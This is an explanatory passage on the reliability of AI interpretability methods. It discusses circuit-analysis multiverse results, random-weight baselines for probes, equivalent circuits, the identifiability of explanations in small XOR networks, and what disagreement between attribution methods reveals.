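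Much of the conflict came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers were responsible, 27% of pairs conflicted on average, compared with 38% for randomly chosen circuits. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges always led to the same statement, but so do random circuits that large, because they include nearly every component. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs conflicted.

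A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the combinations that produced them arguably deserve less weight. Circuits of that size got about half of the examples right, as guessing between two names would, and few analysts would defend one as an explanation. But removing them would not eliminate the conflicts, since 57% of pairs still conflicted among circuits with 2,000 edges. A more serious limitation is that the study covers one old model and one task.

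A multiverse analysis tests inferential robustness, for which Woodward demanded a complete set of assumptions. Mahale's set is incomplete because it includes only the options in one software library. This matters less for a negative result, because a few defensible analyses that contradict each other are enough to show that a claim depends on the analyst's choices. Showing that it doesn't would require testing all the serious alternatives.

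### What a random network would have shown

Agreement and stability are also hard to judge without knowing how often they would occur if there were nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and 1,000 tests at the usual 5% level produce about 50 false alarms by chance.

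The equivalent for AI is to run an entire analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this for probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activity in each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

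This is possible because a random network's output still carries information about the words it was given. If "terrible" always produces the same meaningless pattern, a probe can learn to associate that pattern with negative sentiment. The result shows that better-than-chance accuracy was the wrong test, but it doesn't prove that BERT's training taught it nothing about sentiment. The trained model's advantage did grow in later layers. In a similar comparison for parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.

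The test itself is simple. If B random networks give B scores, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do this well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so researchers can run a basic version of the test with little compute.

The same baseline would help in interpreting agreement between methods. If two methods pick the same component in 80% of trained networks but also in 75% of random ones, the likelihood ratio is barely above 1, and their agreement is almost no evidence about what the network has learned. Comparing agreement with chance can be misleading too. The circuits in Mahale's study overlapped about 45 times as much as random sets of edges would, but a typical pair still had a Jaccard index of only 0.04.

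### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also differ without contradicting each other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a copying task, in which the correct answer after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words had different edges from those for common words, which could suggest that the models handle the two differently.

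But the edges found only in the circuits for some words also helped with the other words. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activity between rare and common words, and the computation still worked. They concluded that the program had found different parts of one mechanism.

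To check that they could have detected a real difference, they trained other small models to follow two rules that used different components. Using their tests, they correctly distinguished the two. They also found that a looser circuit test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a chosen component, can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits may seem equally good under this test only because the test adds most of the missing network to both.

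Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse analysis were not interchangeable. They agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected from how often each was right. This shows that the circuits failed on different examples, but it is weaker evidence that they worked differently, because two incomplete copies of one mechanism could also fail on different examples. Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method, and different methods may define an edge's importance differently.

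### When evidence can single out one explanation

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence could rule out every rival to it. A larger sample can make an explanation more stable by reducing random variation, but it cannot make the explanation identifiable if a rival fits all possible data of that kind equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as a combination of simple logical steps. The typical number of explanations rose steeply as they widened the networks, but fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once. Real language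 models learn far more tasks, so the number of explanations may not grow with size as fast as the small networks suggest.

One reply is that several explanations can be correct. For example, the laws of optics explain a rainbow, and so does an account of what happens to sunlight inside raindrops. Schuster and Boge welcome this kind of variety. The team that studied XOR tried to exclude it by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification. The team also mentions the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model.

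*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. If someone disables one component, the other still produces the right output, so A alone, B alone, and both together are all perfect circuits. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't settle the choice between A alone and B alone, because A and B play identical roles.

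A different experiment does help. Set X to 0, so that the output should be 0, and then force one component to 1:

| Explanation | Output without interference | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the network does | X | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | X | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the third explanation predicts every result. The first two are both true if one claims that A is enough to produce the output and the other claims that B is enough. If they instead claim that only A produces the output and that only B does, they contradict each other and both are false.

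Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings, one of which is magnetized. Looking at or weighing the filings will never reveal which one is magnetized, but a magnet will. They recommend that researchers state which explanations their experiments cannot tell apart. For example, disabling a circuit can show that it affects the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that it is the only source of that behaviour. In a large network, researchers may not know which experiment would distinguish between the explanations.

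### Learning from disagreement

Sarpong and Commey recommend several checks before treating a disagreement as meaningful. Both methods should explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts. They should also make the same comparison, unlike the two scores for the loan applicant's income. The analyst should then check how much of the gap comes from approximation. When methods make different choices, Sarpong and Commey attribute their disagreement to those choices, not to the model.

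This is too strong, as their own example of the flattening curve shows. The slope gave a score of 0.034 and Integrated Gradients gave 0.993. If the function had been a straight line from 0 to 0.993, both methods would have given 0.993. Someone who understands the two methods can therefore infer from the gap that the model's response levels off. Similarly, a stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and we can learn from that difference how water bends light.

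Disagreement between methods can also reveal a backup. In the network with two copies of X, suppose that two circuit-finding programs both try removing B first. The output doesn't change, so both discard B and report that A is responsible. They agree only because they search in the same order. A third program that starts with A would report B instead. An engineer who had seen only the first two reports might delete A to remove the behaviour, but B would keep producing it.
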